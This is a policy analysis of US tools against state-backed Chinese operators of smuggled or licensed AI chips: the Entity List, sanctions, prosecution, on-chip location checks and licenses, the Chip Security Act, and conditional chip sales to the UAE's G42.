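Washington agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule in a trade truce, in exchange for Beijing suspending its limits on rare earth exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Individual listings face the same pressures. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reported that Bessent complained the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Howard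 Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. A state-backed operator can therefore hope that its government will bargain the penalty away. The Committee's answer, the STOP Shells Act, would write the Affiliates Rule into law, making it harder for a president to suspend.

Even if the rule were in force, it would extend a company's listing to its subsidiaries but not to its parent or sister companies. If BIS listed only a phone company's cloud subsidiary, the rest of the group could keep buying but could not legally pass the goods to the subsidiary. Listing China Telecom would not affect China Unicom either, because their common owner is the Chinese government, which BIS has not listed.

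### Blocking and secondary sanctions

Blocking sanctions cover money and services as well as goods. The president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat and issues an order that defines whom Treasury may sanction. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) then names the companies that fit. Anyone in the United States, and any American company abroad, must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a named company and stop trading with it, lending to it or providing services to it. The same applies to any company in which it owns at least 50%, under the OFAC rule that BIS copied for its own rule on affiliates. Banks settle most dollar payments through accounts in the United States, so a named company can no longer pay or receive dollars in most of the world.

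A foreign bank does not have to obey these sanctions when it has no American connection to a transaction, but secondary sanctions are meant to make it comply anyway. Treasury warns that it may cut the bank off from the American financial system if it keeps serving the blocked company, and few international banks would take that risk for one customer. Treasury could make the same threat to a company that repairs the operator's servers or supplies its electrical equipment.

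Secondary sanctions come closest to what supporters of punishment want, since they penalize everyone who serves the operator. They are weakest against lenders that don't need dollars, such as the local-government leasing firm in Shanghai that lent against Blackwell servers. Treasury could name that firm and freeze its American assets, but the firm might have none.

### Prosecuting a state-owned company

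American prosecutors have mostly charged the people who sell or smuggle chips. The chip-smuggling cases the Committee lists involve brokers, front companies and a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and none of the defendants is a state-backed operator. Cadence, an American company that sells chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for exports to China's National University of Defense Technology, which bought the 474-server cluster. Cadence paid because prosecutors could reach it but not the university.

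If prosecutors charged a state-owned operator, it could claim sovereign immunity, the principle that one country's courts do not try another state. The leading case involves Halkbank, a Turkish state-run bank. In 2019 US prosecutors charged it with fraud, money laundering and conspiracy for allegedly helping Iran evade US sanctions. According to The Straits Times' *Turkey's Halkbank, U.S. Justice Department agree to resolve criminal charges, judge says*, they accused the bank of secretly transferring $20 billion of restricted funds and documenting fake food shipments to justify moving oil money.

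Trial judge Richard Berman rejected Halkbank's claim of immunity in 2020. The federal appeals court in Manhattan upheld his ruling in 2021 for a different reason. It found that the charges concerned commercial activity, which the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 does not protect. In 2023 the Supreme Court decided that the act doesn't cover criminal cases, but it told the appeals court to look more closely at whether the bank had immunity under common law, the older body of rules that judges have developed. The appeals court found in October 2024 that the bank did not, and a year later the Supreme Court left that decision in place.

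A state-owned cloud that sells computing power would therefore probably have no immunity from an American criminal case. Its defense would be stronger if the charges concerned a data center that served only the army or a ministry, because courts treat a state's commercial activity differently from its acts as a government. The appeals court's decision binds only the federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The Supreme Court left it in place without endorsing it, so a court in California could decide differently.

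Halkbank lost its immunity claim but escaped punishment. In March 2026 the Justice Department agreed to drop the case if the bank stayed out of transactions that benefit Iran and submitted to an outside review of its compliance. Berman dismissed the indictment on June 17. Cyprus Mail's *Judge dismisses US criminal indictment of Turkey's Halkbank* (2026) reports that the bank paid nothing and admitted no crime. OFAC closed its own inquiry without action, according to TRT World's *Türkiye's Halkbank and US agree on settlement, potentially ending years of litigation*. The US attorney, Jay Clayton, justified the deal partly by citing Turkey's help in freeing Israeli hostages and reaching the 2025 ceasefire in Gaza.

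Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, had raised the case with Trump. A private smuggler has no head of state to do this. State ownership made the bank's immunity claim possible, and it was also the bank's best asset once that claim had failed. One of the bank's executives, Mehmet Hakan Atilla, fared worse. A jury convicted him in 2018, and he served most of a 32-month sentence. Managers of a state-owned cloud operator might take the prospect of prison more seriously than a charge against the company, at least if they travel abroad.

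### Threats against the host country

In the November rule, BIS threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" with trade measures including import restrictions, new license requirements for advanced chips and a lower status in the US export-control system. The foreign companies and people involved could face Entity List designations and temporary export bans. The rule's summary does not define toleration, so BIS has wide discretion to decide whether the term covers a government that investigates slowly or lacks a law under which to prosecute.

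Import restrictions and a lower export-control status would pressure the host government to act by causing economic harm, mostly to people who have nothing to do with the data center. Restrictions on imports from Malaysia would hurt, for example, a furniture factory that exports to the United States, and its owners might then press their government to deal with the chips. With a lower export-control status, more Malaysian companies would need licenses for ordinary American goods. BIS regulates exports, so any import restrictions would presumably have to rest on one of the president's trade powers.

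BIS's license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is a mild version of these measures. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can, which gives the Malaysian government a reason to want to get off the list. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

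Malaysia's promise to make data centers disclose their chip imports came the week before BIS released the rule, according to The Vanguard USA, so the published threat cannot have caused it. Such threats make sense against countries that sell a lot to the United States and are merely lenient toward another country's operator. China has less export-control status to lose because it is already under a US arms embargo, and its foreign ministry condemned the rule as "long-arm jurisdiction."

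### What each step would do to a state telecom company

A hypothetical Chinese state telecom company has 300 million phone customers and a cloud subsidiary. The subsidiary has 10,000 Chinese AI chips and 6,000 smuggled H100s in China, and 2,000 H100s in Malaysia. It bought the Malaysian chips without a license in late 2025, when exporters were unsure whether the headquarters test still applied. It also has 5,000 H200s on order under the January rule. If each chip counts as roughly one H100, the company expects to have the equivalent of 23,000 H100s.

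| Step | What it stops | What keeps running | Who else it hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia refuses to sell or provide support | Direct sales and Nvidia's engineers | All 18,000 installed chips | Almost nobody |
| BIS lists the cloud subsidiary | The 5,000 H200s, plus parts and software under US rules | All 18,000 chips and the phone network | Nvidia and the server maker |
| BIS lists the parent, with the Affiliates Rule in force | US-controlled goods for the whole group | The chips, and the phone network until it needs new equipment | Phone users and American network suppliers |
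| Treasury blocks the parent | Dollar payments, American loans and services | The chips, and phone service within China | American lenders, foreign phone companies and travelers |
| Treasury threatens secondary sanctions | Business with most international banks and suppliers | The chips, and anything Chinese banks finance in yuan | Foreign banks and their customers |
| Washington threatens Malaysia | The 2,000 H100s there, if Malaysia closes the site | The 16,000 chips in China | Malaysian exporters |

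The Entity List reduces the company's computing power the most, because the company loses the 5,000 H200s, a little over a fifth of what it expected to have. The later financial steps are far more disruptive but don't remove any more chips. If 5% of the 6,000 smuggled H100s failed each year and weren't replaced, about 5,100 would be left after three years. More would be left if the smuggler were still in business to supply replacements.

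Phone users would suffer mainly if the parent company were listed. Their phones would keep working, but the company would have trouble replacing American equipment and updating the software in its network. Blocking sanctions would also affect Americans with family in China. US sanctions law exempts personal communications that transfer nothing of value, but American phone companies pay Chinese ones to connect calls, and they would need Treasury's permission to keep paying them. Treasury often grants such permission in advance to limit harm to bystanders, which also reduces the pressure on the company.

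Secondary sanctions are the riskiest step, because the company's main lenders are likely to be China's big state banks. If Treasury threatened those banks and they kept lending, it would have to back down or cut off banks that finance trade with most of the world. European or Gulf banks would be easier to deter, but the company could probably manage without them.

American regulators have already imposed narrower measures on the real China Telecom. In October 2021, the Federal Communications Commission revoked its authority to operate in the United States, finding it "highly likely to be forced to comply with Chinese government requests." The New York Stock Exchange delisted it the same year, after an executive order barred Americans from investing in it and similar companies. Neither measure affected its network in China. The Committee found that Chinese services reselling unauthorized access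 to American AI models send their traffic over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom.

With every step in the table in effect, the imaginary company would still have 16,000 of its 23,000 chips, all in China. Burnham's proposal would make it unlawful to keep using the 2,000 in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government could close that site. The proposal would not help with the 6,000 smuggled H100s in China, because the company already breaks US law whenever it knowingly uses them.

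## The case for putting the limits in the chips

None of these penalties would switch off a chip in a Chinese data center. Some analysts and members of Congress therefore favor on-chip measures, which are functions in a chip or its firmware (the basic software that runs it) that report or restrict where or how the chip is used. They argue that if no inspector can enter the data center and no local court will rule against its owner, the limits have to be built into the chip.

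If BIS officers got into a China Telecom site, they could count the servers but would learn almost nothing about what the servers had been doing. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that an AI data center holds no physical trace that would distinguish a forbidden computation from a permitted one.

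Because most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, the United States and its partners could add a feature to every new chip without asking the country that buys it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the producing states agree to do this. Its list of possible features, which includes location checks, networking limits and remote enforcement, draws on a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

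### Checking where a chip is

The best-developed idea is to locate a chip by timing its reply to a message. Modern AI chips each contain a secret key for signing messages, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described how this works in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long the reply took. If each message contains a new random number, the chip can't prepare its answer in advance.

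No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, and it answers a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip is at most 300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km from the server. That rules out Guangzhou, about 2,600 km from Singapore, and the island of Hainan, almost 2,000 km away. Light in optical fiber moves at about two-thirds of its full speed, which would lower the limit to 1,000 km, but a careful checker would use 1,500 km in case part of the route was a radio link. Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 km from Singapore, so a fiber round trip takes at least 3 milliseconds, which leaves 7 for network equipment and for the chip to sign its reply.

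A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less. On a congested network the same chip might take 25 milliseconds to reply, which would only show that it was within 3,750 km, far enough to include Guangzhou. The server can try again and keep the fastest time. An operator can add delay but can't remove it, so a chip may look farther away than it is but never nearer, as long as nobody has copied its key. To show that a chip was in Guangzhou, BIS would need a server close to Guangzhou and an operator willing to let the chip reply. China Telecom could block the messages. BIS would then know that the chip had stopped replying, which might mean that it was smuggled, broken, or stored in a warehouse.

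Transformer reports that developers have demonstrated the technique on Nvidia's H100. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the technique may not require new hardware, though the chips may have to be online. The paper also describes a method in which chips locate themselves using cell towers and similar signals. This method would need an antenna on each chip and two to four years of development, and it may be hard to make robust.

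Location checks are most useful when a reseller in a third country sends chips on to a state-backed operator, but they don't help if the operator has the chips lawfully and breaks a rule about their use. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 75,000 for Alibaba, although none had shipped by then. If Alibaba had received its chips and rented some to the Chinese army, location checks would still have shown the chips in their approved location.

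### Licenses that run out

An expiring license gives the outside government something to withhold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version called offline licensing. Each chip gets a budget of computation, and a counter in the chip or its firmware tracks how much it has used. When the budget runs out, the chip shuts down or slows severely until a central authority approves a new budget.

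The license could be a small file, signed by the authority, that names the chip and an expiry date. A technician could deliver it on a drive, so the chip would not need to connect to the internet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that the authority could refuse to renew the license unless the chip reported its activity or location. If the location check were blocked, the operator would then lose the use of the chip when the license expired.

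An H100 running at two quadrillion 8-bit operations a second would use up a budget of 5.2 sextillion operations in 30 days. A smuggler who diverted the chip the day after a renewal would therefore get a month's use out of it, or two months if it was busy half the time. A smaller budget would reduce that gain, but honest operators would have to renew more often, and one late renewal could stop a training run on thousands of chips.

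Some of the hardware needed to enforce limits in chips already exists. RAND, an American research organization, found that Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic between chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). RAND's analysts suggested adapting these counters and adding logic that enforces a maximum set in a license. But the counters were designed to help engineers tune their programs, not to withstand an owner who wants a false reading.

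### Limits on large clusters

Developers who train a large model split the work among thousands of chips, which must exchange results constantly. Chips that answer users' questions can mostly work in small groups. A chipmaker could therefore limit how fast a chip communicates with chips outside its own server, and the operator would have machines that run models well but train large ones badly. The limit would work from the first day without license renewals or reports.

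In principle, such a feature could enforce something close to the November rule by refusing fast connections once a cluster passed the rule's limit, about 94 H100 servers. However, that limit applies only to customers headquartered in places such as China, and a chip can't tell where its customer is headquartered. A Malaysian university would face the same limit unless Nvidia sold two versions, and smugglers would then favor the unlimited one. The limit also wouldn't stop a state-backed operator from running finished models for its army, and it would matter less if developers learned to train with less communication between chips.

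### Reports of use and withheld updates

A chip that can count operations and sign records can also report what it has done. The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which puts a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor every instruction and data transfer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that this processor could count operations without counting any twice. FlexHEG's designers also want governments to be able to program it with jointly agreed rules, so that it would block forbidden work as well as record it.

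A chip that can only report a violation, without blocking it, gives regulators more information but little else. Suppose BIS learned that 6,000 smuggled H100s in Guangzhou had been used throughout October to train one model. It could add the operator to the Entity List, which it can already do on weaker evidence, but the training would continue.

The manufacturer can also withhold firmware updates from an operator that fails a check. The chips would keep working, but the operator would miss fixes for faults and security holes, and perhaps support for newer software. This disadvantage would grow slowly over the life of the chip. But if a license can only be added to an existing chip through new firmware, the owner of a smuggled chip can avoid the license by not installing the update.

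| Measure | What the enforcing state gains | Does it stop the operator without the host state? | The operator's easiest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Proof that a chip is near a given server | No | Block the messages |
| Signed report of use | A record of the chip's work | No | Send nothing |
| Expiring license | The power to refuse renewal | Yes, when the license runs out | Break the chip's security |
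| Cluster limit | Chips that train large models badly | Yes, for large training runs | Break the security, or only run models |
| Withheld updates | Chips that gradually fall behind | Slowly and in part | Keep the old firmware |

### An owner with a laboratory

A private cloud company in Malaysia that tampers with its chips risks losing its contracts and possibly being taken to court. A state-owned operator in Guangzhou can pass a chip to a government laboratory, which can study it for as long as it likes. Since buying the chip is legal there, a Chinese prosecutor seems very unlikely to object if someone opens it.

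The laboratory could try to extract the chip's secret key, alter its firmware, or physically bypass the part that enforces the limit. The state's hackers could instead attack the authority that signs the licenses. Any of these attacks could defeat an expiring license. A stolen chip key would also undermine location checks, because whoever held it could impersonate the chip.

Researchers who favor on-chip limits acknowledge their weaknesses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges firmware licenses on current chips "very unlikely to be secure against state actors," and finds it unclear whether today's chips could protect their keys against a physical attack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says on-chip verification "faces severe, unsolved hardware security challenges." *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that on-chip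 mechanisms have "low technological readiness" and no working prototypes. It adds that a separate FlexHEG processor is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure.

The H100 demonstrations showed that a location check works when the owner cooperates, but a state-backed operator that has smuggled its chips won't cooperate. Much of the research concerns treaties, in which each government has agreed to limits and has some interest in proving that it keeps them. China has not agreed to American export controls, so its operators would gain nothing from passing a check unless they wanted more chips.

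One suggested fix is to add security cameras and seals that would show if someone had tampered with a chip. That requires physical access to the site, and so permission from the government that refused inspectors. A chip that erased its own key when opened would avoid this problem, if engineers could make the mechanism reliable. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* reports a conclusion that such hardware is possible in principle but may take several years to develop and deploy.

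### One chip or a whole fleet

Breaking one chip in a laboratory would not by itself free thousands of others. The cost per chip is the research cost divided by the number of chips, plus the cost of the work on each one. Suppose the research costs $60 million. In one design, all the chips share a flaw, and a technician can use it for $100 a chip. In another, every chip has its own key and a laboratory has to open each one, at $50,000 a chip. These figures are invented, but they show what matters:

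| Cost per chip | 1 chip | 6,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw that all the chips share | $60 million | $10,100 | $700 |
| Each chip needs its own laboratory work | $60 million | $60,000 | $50,600 |

A smuggler with eight chips would give up in either case. With the shared flaw, the state telecom company with 6,000 smuggled H100s would pay far less to defeat the limits on each chip than the chip's roughly $62,500 share of a $500,000 server. With the stronger design, it would pay about as much as each chip is worth, and a laboratory that handled 20 chips a day would need 300 days for the 6,000 and almost 14 years for 100,000.

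State backing helps mostly with the research cost. A government can pay for the research once and give the results to China Telecom, China Unicom and Alibaba, which spreads the cost over all the country's chips. State backing doesn't help much if every chip needs separate work. Designers who expect to face a state should therefore worry less about the cost of the first break than about keeping the cost of later breaks from falling much. A fix for a shared flaw would reach new chips, but the owner of the old ones could refuse to install it.

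### The backdoor dispute

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to get into a system) in the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for China to comply with US controls. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking features and claims by American experts that the technology for locating Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

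Nvidia answered that its chips had no backdoors through which anyone could access or control them remotely. A few days later its security chief, David Reber, published a post opposing kill switches in principle. He argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw for hackers to find, and compared it to the Clipper chip, a failed American plan from the 1990s for encryption with a government-held key. He distinguished a kill switch from optional software that the customer controls, such as a program for finding a lost phone.

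The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and Beijing had a commercial reason to steer buyers toward Chinese chips. But American researchers had proposed exactly these functions, and a Chinese company that bought the chips could not easily confirm that the chips lacked them. Nvidia's customers elsewhere might reasonably ask for the same assurance.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia then built the kind of optional program that Reber had described. When it launched in December 2025, Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* that it had no kill switch. The customer installs the program, which estimates the chips' location from their operating data and network delays. In May 2026 Nvidia made it generally available for free as Fleet Intelligence, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

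Nvidia's location-verification software did not stay entirely optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report in November 2026 that cloud companies in the region had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all "non-US Neocloud providers," which are cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The software lets them prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Morales, 2026) recalled Nvidia's earlier insistence that it put no secret tracking devices in its products, though Nvidia could fairly reply that this program isn't secret.

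Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, at most about 1% of the tens of millions in approved countries. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a company that ignores it. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

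The requirement will have some effect on companies that want more Nvidia chips, though some state-backed operators need little persuading; G42 already tracks its chips voluntarily. It will have almost no effect on a Chinese state operator with smuggled chips, which isn't Nvidia's customer and would not install the program. A phone company with a cloud business may not count as a neocloud.

Knowing where the chips are can also give false comfort, because even a correct count does not show who is renting them. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that Nvidia had studied all of its deployments and "counted every one" of the chips. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed later that month.

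### The Chip Security Act

The bill Cotton introduced in the US Congress in 2025 gave the commerce secretary 180 days after enactment to require location verification on the chips it covered, but did not name a technique. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. That version would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion and direct the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

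The bill then moved into the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. By November it was in the Senate's version, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, became the last of the leaders to approve including it in the final package. The Act was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the package, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

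The final text, as Eastland describes it, requires less than most of the research proposes. Exporters could ship advanced AI chips only with some means of tracking the chips' location or monitoring the owner's inventory, to keep the chips out of China and similar countries. Software that a customer installs might meet this requirement. Nvidia and other companies had earlier argued, through an industry group, that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's decision to require its own program weakens that objection. None of the provisions that Eastland and the others describe would switch off a chip.

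The Act could still hinder a state-backed operator, because its smuggled chips usually pass through a country that does cooperate with Washington. If 500 chips sold to a Malaysian company stopped responding, BIS could ask Malaysia to visit the warehouse within weeks, and the seller could refuse the next order. A buyer who wanted 80,500 chips for a site like the Yiwu compound would need many such sellers and would soon run out of them. But BIS would need staff to follow up the alerts, and Transformer describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained.

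### Refusal, abuse and older chips

China's reaction in 2025 suggests that some buyers would refuse chips with these functions. Parameter, an investment news site, reported that Chinese officials blocked domestic technology companies from buying Nvidia hardware after security reviews, though Beijing later approved H200 purchases by Alibaba and others. Supporters of the Chip Security Act think the buyers have little choice. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. McGuire advocates the controls, and how fast Chinese factories can close the gap is disputed.

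If China refused to buy chips with built-in limits, those in Washington who want it to have no advanced chips would not mind. Those who want to sell China chips and keep some control over them would lose out, because the controls work only in chips that people buy. Refusal would also make older chips without limits more valuable.

A disabling function worries friendly customers more than Chinese ones, who already expect to be cut off. Whoever controls license renewals, or a hacker who stole the signing key, could stop a hospital's computers in Germany or a bank's in Brazil. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for rare earths, so foreign governments would have reason to fear that it would bargain with chip licenses too.

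*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a license system could give the outside party visibility without a veto. Under another proposal, multiparty control, several parties would have to agree before anyone could disable the chips. Delivering licenses on a drive would also remove the need for a permanent connection that an attacker could use. The first two proposals don't work well against a state-backed operator. A license without a veto would only give the outside party information. Multiparty control could reassure Germany if Germany were one of the parties, but China would ask for the same role, and a Chinese vote on whether to disable China Telecom's chips would make the function useless there.

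The hardest objection to answer is that new features would not affect chips operators already have, such as the telecom company's 6,000 smuggled H100s. Under the compliance-locking scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, governments might have to find older clusters separately, probably with satellite images and other non-technical methods. Supporters can correctly reply that old chips wear out and fall behind, but if secure hardware takes several years to develop, operators will keep buying unprotected chips in the meantime. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that the US government could shorten the wait by giving Nvidia a defense contract to design the hardware, and could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry, to make the company prioritize the work.

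## The case for admitting the operator on conditions

No law requires G42 to track its chips, but it does so because it wants to buy more. Supporters of conditional access rely on that motive. They would sell advanced chips to a state-backed operator that accepts terms on its suppliers, security and customers, and stop selling if it broke them. In April 2026 the State Department promised the UAE continued access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance," according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Soliman, an analyst at the Middle East Institute, adds in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) that such sales tie the Gulf to American technology while the region builds far more data centers.

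The main argument against punishment is that once BIS has listed an operator, the operator has no orders left to lose and no reason to open its records. An operator that gets its chips in batches always risks losing the next batch.

That stake is large for G42. The US-UAE agreement of May 2025 envisioned 100,000 Nvidia chips a year for the company, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. G42 and its American partners are building a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. Soliman estimates that one gigawatt can power roughly 500,000 chips, so the full campus would need about 2.5 million. The 35,000 chips that Washington approved for G42 in 2025 would use 7% of one gigawatt. The threat to stop deliveries weakens as the campus fills, but chips age, and G42 would soon want newer ones.

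### The break with Chinese suppliers

Until 2023, G42 bought servers and other data center equipment from Huawei, a Chinese technology company under US sanctions, and held about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's owner. American officials warned the Emiratis that China might be using G42 to get American technology. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said G42 would phase out Huawei hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the Financial Times (Confino, 2023, *‘We cannot work with both sides’*). He presented this as a commercial decision, since G42 needed its American partners more than its Chinese ones. G42 also agreed to sell its Chinese shareholdings in exchange for assured access to American chips and other AI technology (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*).

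Washington had also been making threats. Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, reportedly warned senior Emirati officials that it was "one strike and you're out," according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025). American officials had discussed putting G42 on the Entity List before they decided to let it obtain chips on conditions, according to Il Giornale's *L'uomo della CIA e la missione nel Golfo*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation. People who favor punishment can therefore argue that these threats contributed to G42's change of course.

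The same investigation describes how Washington checked the company's promises. In 2023 the CIA sent a senior officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to judge whether to trust G42 and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon. When American intelligence found something that contradicted G42's promises to distance itself from China, Gannon hinted at the problem to the Emiratis. G42 later said it had removed about $150 million of Huawei equipment and let the American side check its data centers and staff, according to NEWSru.co.il's account of the *WSJ* investigation.

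The United States raised problems and the company fixed them, which supporters could call a success. But telling the company what inspectors have found shows only that it will fix those problems. Critics in the Biden administration said Gannon had grown too close to the Emirati leadership and had helped Washington overlook signs of remaining Chinese ties.

### Microsoft's stake

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat for Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (Microsoft, 2024). The two companies also made an assurance agreement, developed with the US and UAE governments. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the agreement sets binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI.

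A director can see board papers and ask difficult questions, which is more access than BIS has ever had to a Chinese state operator. But Smith cannot outvote Tahnoon, the chairman and controlling shareholder. Microsoft is also a doubtful monitor, because it says it plans to invest $15.2 billion in the UAE by the end of 2029 and would lose a partner if it reported a serious breach.

By October 2025, G42 was barring Chinese nationals from working at its data centers, buying its hardware only from Western countries and keeping its AI servers physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Its monitoring could also detect changes in computing load that might mean a customer was training a very large model. Despite these measures, the first round of approvals under the 2025 agreement excluded G42 and went only to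 American companies operating in the UAE.

### The missile software report

On October 25, 2025, the Financial Times reported that US spy agencies had obtained intelligence in 2022 that G42 had given technology to Huawei, and that China had used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Two of the newspaper's sources said the technology included software to optimize the missiles' flight. According to Middle East Eye's summary of the report, it was unclear whether G42 knew of the military use, and the UAE may not have broken any law. The Week reported that G42 rejected the claims as "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent."

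No government has publicly confirmed the report. Even if it is accurate, the transfer took place before G42 promised to leave Huawei, so it would not breach the conditions. It would still matter to anyone deciding how far to trust the company. In FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), Jack Burnham called the report unconfirmed but urged the administration to review the intelligence and consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE and revoking existing licenses.

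### The approvals of November 2025

Twenty-five days after the report, the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy chips with the computing power of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's most advanced product at the time. Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements," and BIS would monitor compliance, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

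The department did not publish the requirements, and people familiar with the deals would not describe the requirements to Bloomberg, according to its report in NDTV Profit, *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*. Soliman supports the sales, but he too wants the government to publish the terms so that chipmakers and data center companies know what to build. Publishing them would also let outsiders judge whether either company had broken the terms.

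Humain's known conditions are less demanding than G42's. Humain has publicly vowed not to buy Huawei equipment, whereas G42 also had to remove any it already owned and sell its shares in Chinese companies. Humain's chairman is Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, so an American official who complained about the company would be complaining about the country's effective ruler. But Humain still needs licenses, because the relief G42 received in July 2026 applied only to the UAE.

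### Cryptographic tracking

In February 2026 G42 announced its "intent to develop" an assurance framework for its American chips. The main part would be a "common operating picture," a continuous record of where the chips are, who physically controls them and whether their use is authorized. G42 would keep the chips in what it calls its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of secure facilities with screened staff and constant logging. It also plans to use cryptography to track use down to the token, the small chunk of text that a language model reads or writes. G42 did not explain how, but presumably the system would sign a record of each job as it ran, so that nobody could later alter it undetected.

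Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the common operating picture could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was using G42's clusters improperly. Combs reported in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that Helberg also described it as a voluntary pilot. In April the State Department said that the secure environment was already operating, but that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture. The first chips reached the UAE by May. The embassy still calls the picture a pilot in an account it updated after the July rule, so the chips began to arrive before the monitoring that Helberg had praised was fully in place.

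### The rule of July 2026

On July 10, 2026, BIS put the UAE in the country group for close partners and stopped requiring licenses for chips going to approved buyers there (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The approved buyers are the UAE's government agencies, including its armed forces; eight American companies and their subsidiaries; and G42 and its cloud division, Core42. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license for advanced AI chips.

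BIS left state-owned corporations out of the blanket approval for government agencies. The telecom group e&, in which the federal government holds 60%, would have to apply, and BIS would consider its "compliance capabilities and track record." The same applies to contractors of government agencies. Treating state companies differently from agencies makes some sense, because a state company may rent computing power to outsiders and a ministry usually does not. But the approval for government agencies has no expiry date and covers the defense ministry.

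G42's approval lapses after 270 days, on April 6, 2027. BIS says in the rule's introduction that G42 and Core42 must either become "U.S. companies" by then or apply to keep their status. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide on an application, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The legally binding part of the rule does not mention U.S. companies and provides only that the approval expires on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. So G42 could reincorporate in Delaware and still need notice from BIS to keep its approval.

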